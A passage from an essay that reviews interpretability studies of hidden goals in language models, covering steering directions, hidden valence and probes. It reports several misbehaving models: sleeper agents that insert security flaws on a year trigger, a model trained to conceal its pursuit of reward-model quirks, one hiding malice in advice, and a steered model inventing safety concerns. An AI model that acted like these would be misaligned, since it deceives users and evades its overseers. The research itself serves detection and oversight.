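Finding a direction that controls choices also doesn't show where a goal is stored. When Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction from Gemma's activations, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices. Although the preference direction steers Gemma's choices well, Gemma can evidently choose without it, probably because other directions carry enough of the same information. Developers who removed one direction for a dangerous goal could therefore leave the goal largely intact.

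The same direction seems to affect what Gemma says about itself. In a few examples, Gemma rated its willingness to do a task 0 out of 10 under strong negative steering and 12 out of 10 under strong positive steering. This fits the idea that choices and self-reports share a source, but the evidence is only anecdotal, and steering this strong changed Gemma's whole manner. Under negative steering it invented safety concerns about harmless requests, and under positive steering it rejected work as beneath it.

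### Hidden states behind identical text

Most steering experiments change a model's words, and the model can then react to those words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a way to separate this reaction from the direct effect of steering. As a model processes a conversation, it saves intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache and uses them when processing later tokens. Normally the text determines what is in the cache, but if researchers steer the model while it reads part of the text, the cache will differ even though every word is the same.

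The researchers first built a direction for valence, meaning how good or bad a state is, from short passages about states such as contentment and dread. In the main experiment, a model described two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as Zone W6 and Zone H0, six times each without steering. They then fed the finished conversation back into the model and steered it only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

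Their measure was the choice margin:

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

In one conversation with OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the margin was 1.78 without steering and 3.53 after positive steering. If the model had to choose one of the two zones, its probability of choosing the steered one would rise from about 86% to 97%. It chose Zone W6 both times, which is why the researchers used probabilities instead of counting choices.

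Across 160 such conversations, OLMo's preference for the steered zone rose steadily with the strength and sign of the steering. Berg and Kaiser found robust effects in five of seven models, all but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They also asked which zone the models would avoid, and the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, as expected if the models were responding to something good or bad about the zone. When they combined the answers to both questions, in all seven models the valence direction had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions, although Gemma's effect shrank under the strongest steering.

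Most models could still repeat the passages about as accurately under steering as before, so steering did not work simply by corrupting their memory of the text. Steering along directions for other contrasts, such as indoors versus outdoors, had smaller effects in the five models with robust results.

These experiments show that a hidden state can affect a choice even when nothing in the text reveals it. In OLMo, the representation also existed before it had much effect on behaviour. Hidden valence hardly affected choices in the version without post-training. The effect appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour answers that evaluators preferred. But the valence direction was almost identical before and after, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. A probe for valence could therefore have worked on the early model, even though the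 state it measured had little influence on this kind of choice.

### Whose valence the model acted on

To test whether the models were acting on a state of their own, Berg and Kaiser rewrote the conversations so that a woman called Maya visited the zones. They steered the models during the passages about her visits and again asked them to choose for themselves. The table shows the effect of steering during Maya's visits divided by the effect of steering during the model's own.

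| Setting | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, main wording | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, asking which zone the model would choose or avoid being sent to | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | Not tested |

Ratios near 1 mean that who made the visit hardly mattered. The ratios vary with the wording, and the model's own visits counted somewhat more when both visitors were in the same conversation. In that version, Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone Sam, who had never been to either, would choose. Steering affected these predictions at least as much as it affected the model's own choice.

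The most natural interpretation is that the models treated the hidden valence as a fact about the zone that would matter to anyone. A person who learned that a restaurant was unpleasant might avoid it and expect others to avoid it, without having felt bad there. So the effect does not show that a model has a goal of improving its own state.

Berg and Kaiser's experiments also don't show that a model has two attitudes to the zone. They resemble the study of Bob in that the visible text and the hidden information can conflict. In some models, negative steering even reversed a preference for the zone with the more pleasant description. But in the study of Bob, two measures seemed to depend on different information. Here the text and the hidden state both affected a single measure, the choice margin, so one evaluation that combined them would produce the same result. A better test would also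 ask the models to rate the zones. If ratings depended only on the text and choices only on the hidden state, the parallel would be much closer, though Greenwald and Nosek's objection would still apply.

In one further experiment, a model's words do seem to conflict with its actions. Berg and Kaiser steered OLMo during a conversation and gave it tools that could apply or remove an unspecified "adjustment" to its processing. It removed full-strength negative steering on about 35% of turns, compared with 4% to 5% for positive steering and about 7% for random directions. In one turn, it both reset its processing and wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences.

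That reply is consistent with the behaviour, since a system could have no experiences and still tend to remove certain states. The question was also a poor match for the behaviour, because the researchers asked how things were going, not whether OLMo wanted the adjustment gone. They also didn't separate the effect of the hidden state from the effect of the words OLMo had written under steering, so it may have reset itself because its own replies had become gloomy. OLMo did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than it used the same tool when the researchers had imposed no steering (13.5% against 10% of conversations).

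### Models trained to have a known hidden aim

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a hidden aim into a model, because they then know what a good probe should find and what an honest self-report should mention.

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training improved the model's visible behaviour but left the hidden behaviour largely in place. Of all the results here, this is the most like an old attitude that survives beneath a new one. But inserting flaws when a certain year appears is a narrow habit, and it would be a goal only if the model also pursued the same outcome by other means in other situations.

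Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a probe for these models from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly separated prompts that would trigger the hidden behaviour from those that would not. The triggers were artificial and may have been unusually easy to detect. The researchers also supplied the "yes" and "no" answers themselves, so the study compared the probe with the models' behaviour, not with their self-reports.

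In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, gave a model something closer to a goal. They taught it that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, had odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes. The model learned to satisfy these preferences, including some it had never practised satisfying. It generally concealed this when asked, but revealed what it knew when researchers had it write the user's side of the conversation. Teams of auditors also found related features in its activations. These features and the user messages it wrote showed only that the model knew about the supposed preferences. The evidence that it aimed to satisfy them came from its behaviour.

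Gilg and colleagues tested their method on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its choices between tasks correlated at −.14 with those of the ordinary version. The ordinary version's preference probe still predicted the malicious version's choices, with a positive correlation of about .25. Again, the researchers compared the probe with choices rather than self-reports, and the choices already showed much of the difference between the two versions.

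None of these studies compares a probe for a trained goal with the model's own statement of that goal. To do so, researchers could train a model to pursue a known outcome in many different tasks and to deny it when asked. They would fit the probe on some of the tasks, test it on the others, and ask the model about the goal in equally specific terms. If the probe correctly detected the goal while the model denied it, that would be a real dissociation, but one goal and a trained lie could explain it. To show that the model had two goals, researchers would also need to show that the goal it admitted to guided its choices and remained after they trained the hidden one away.
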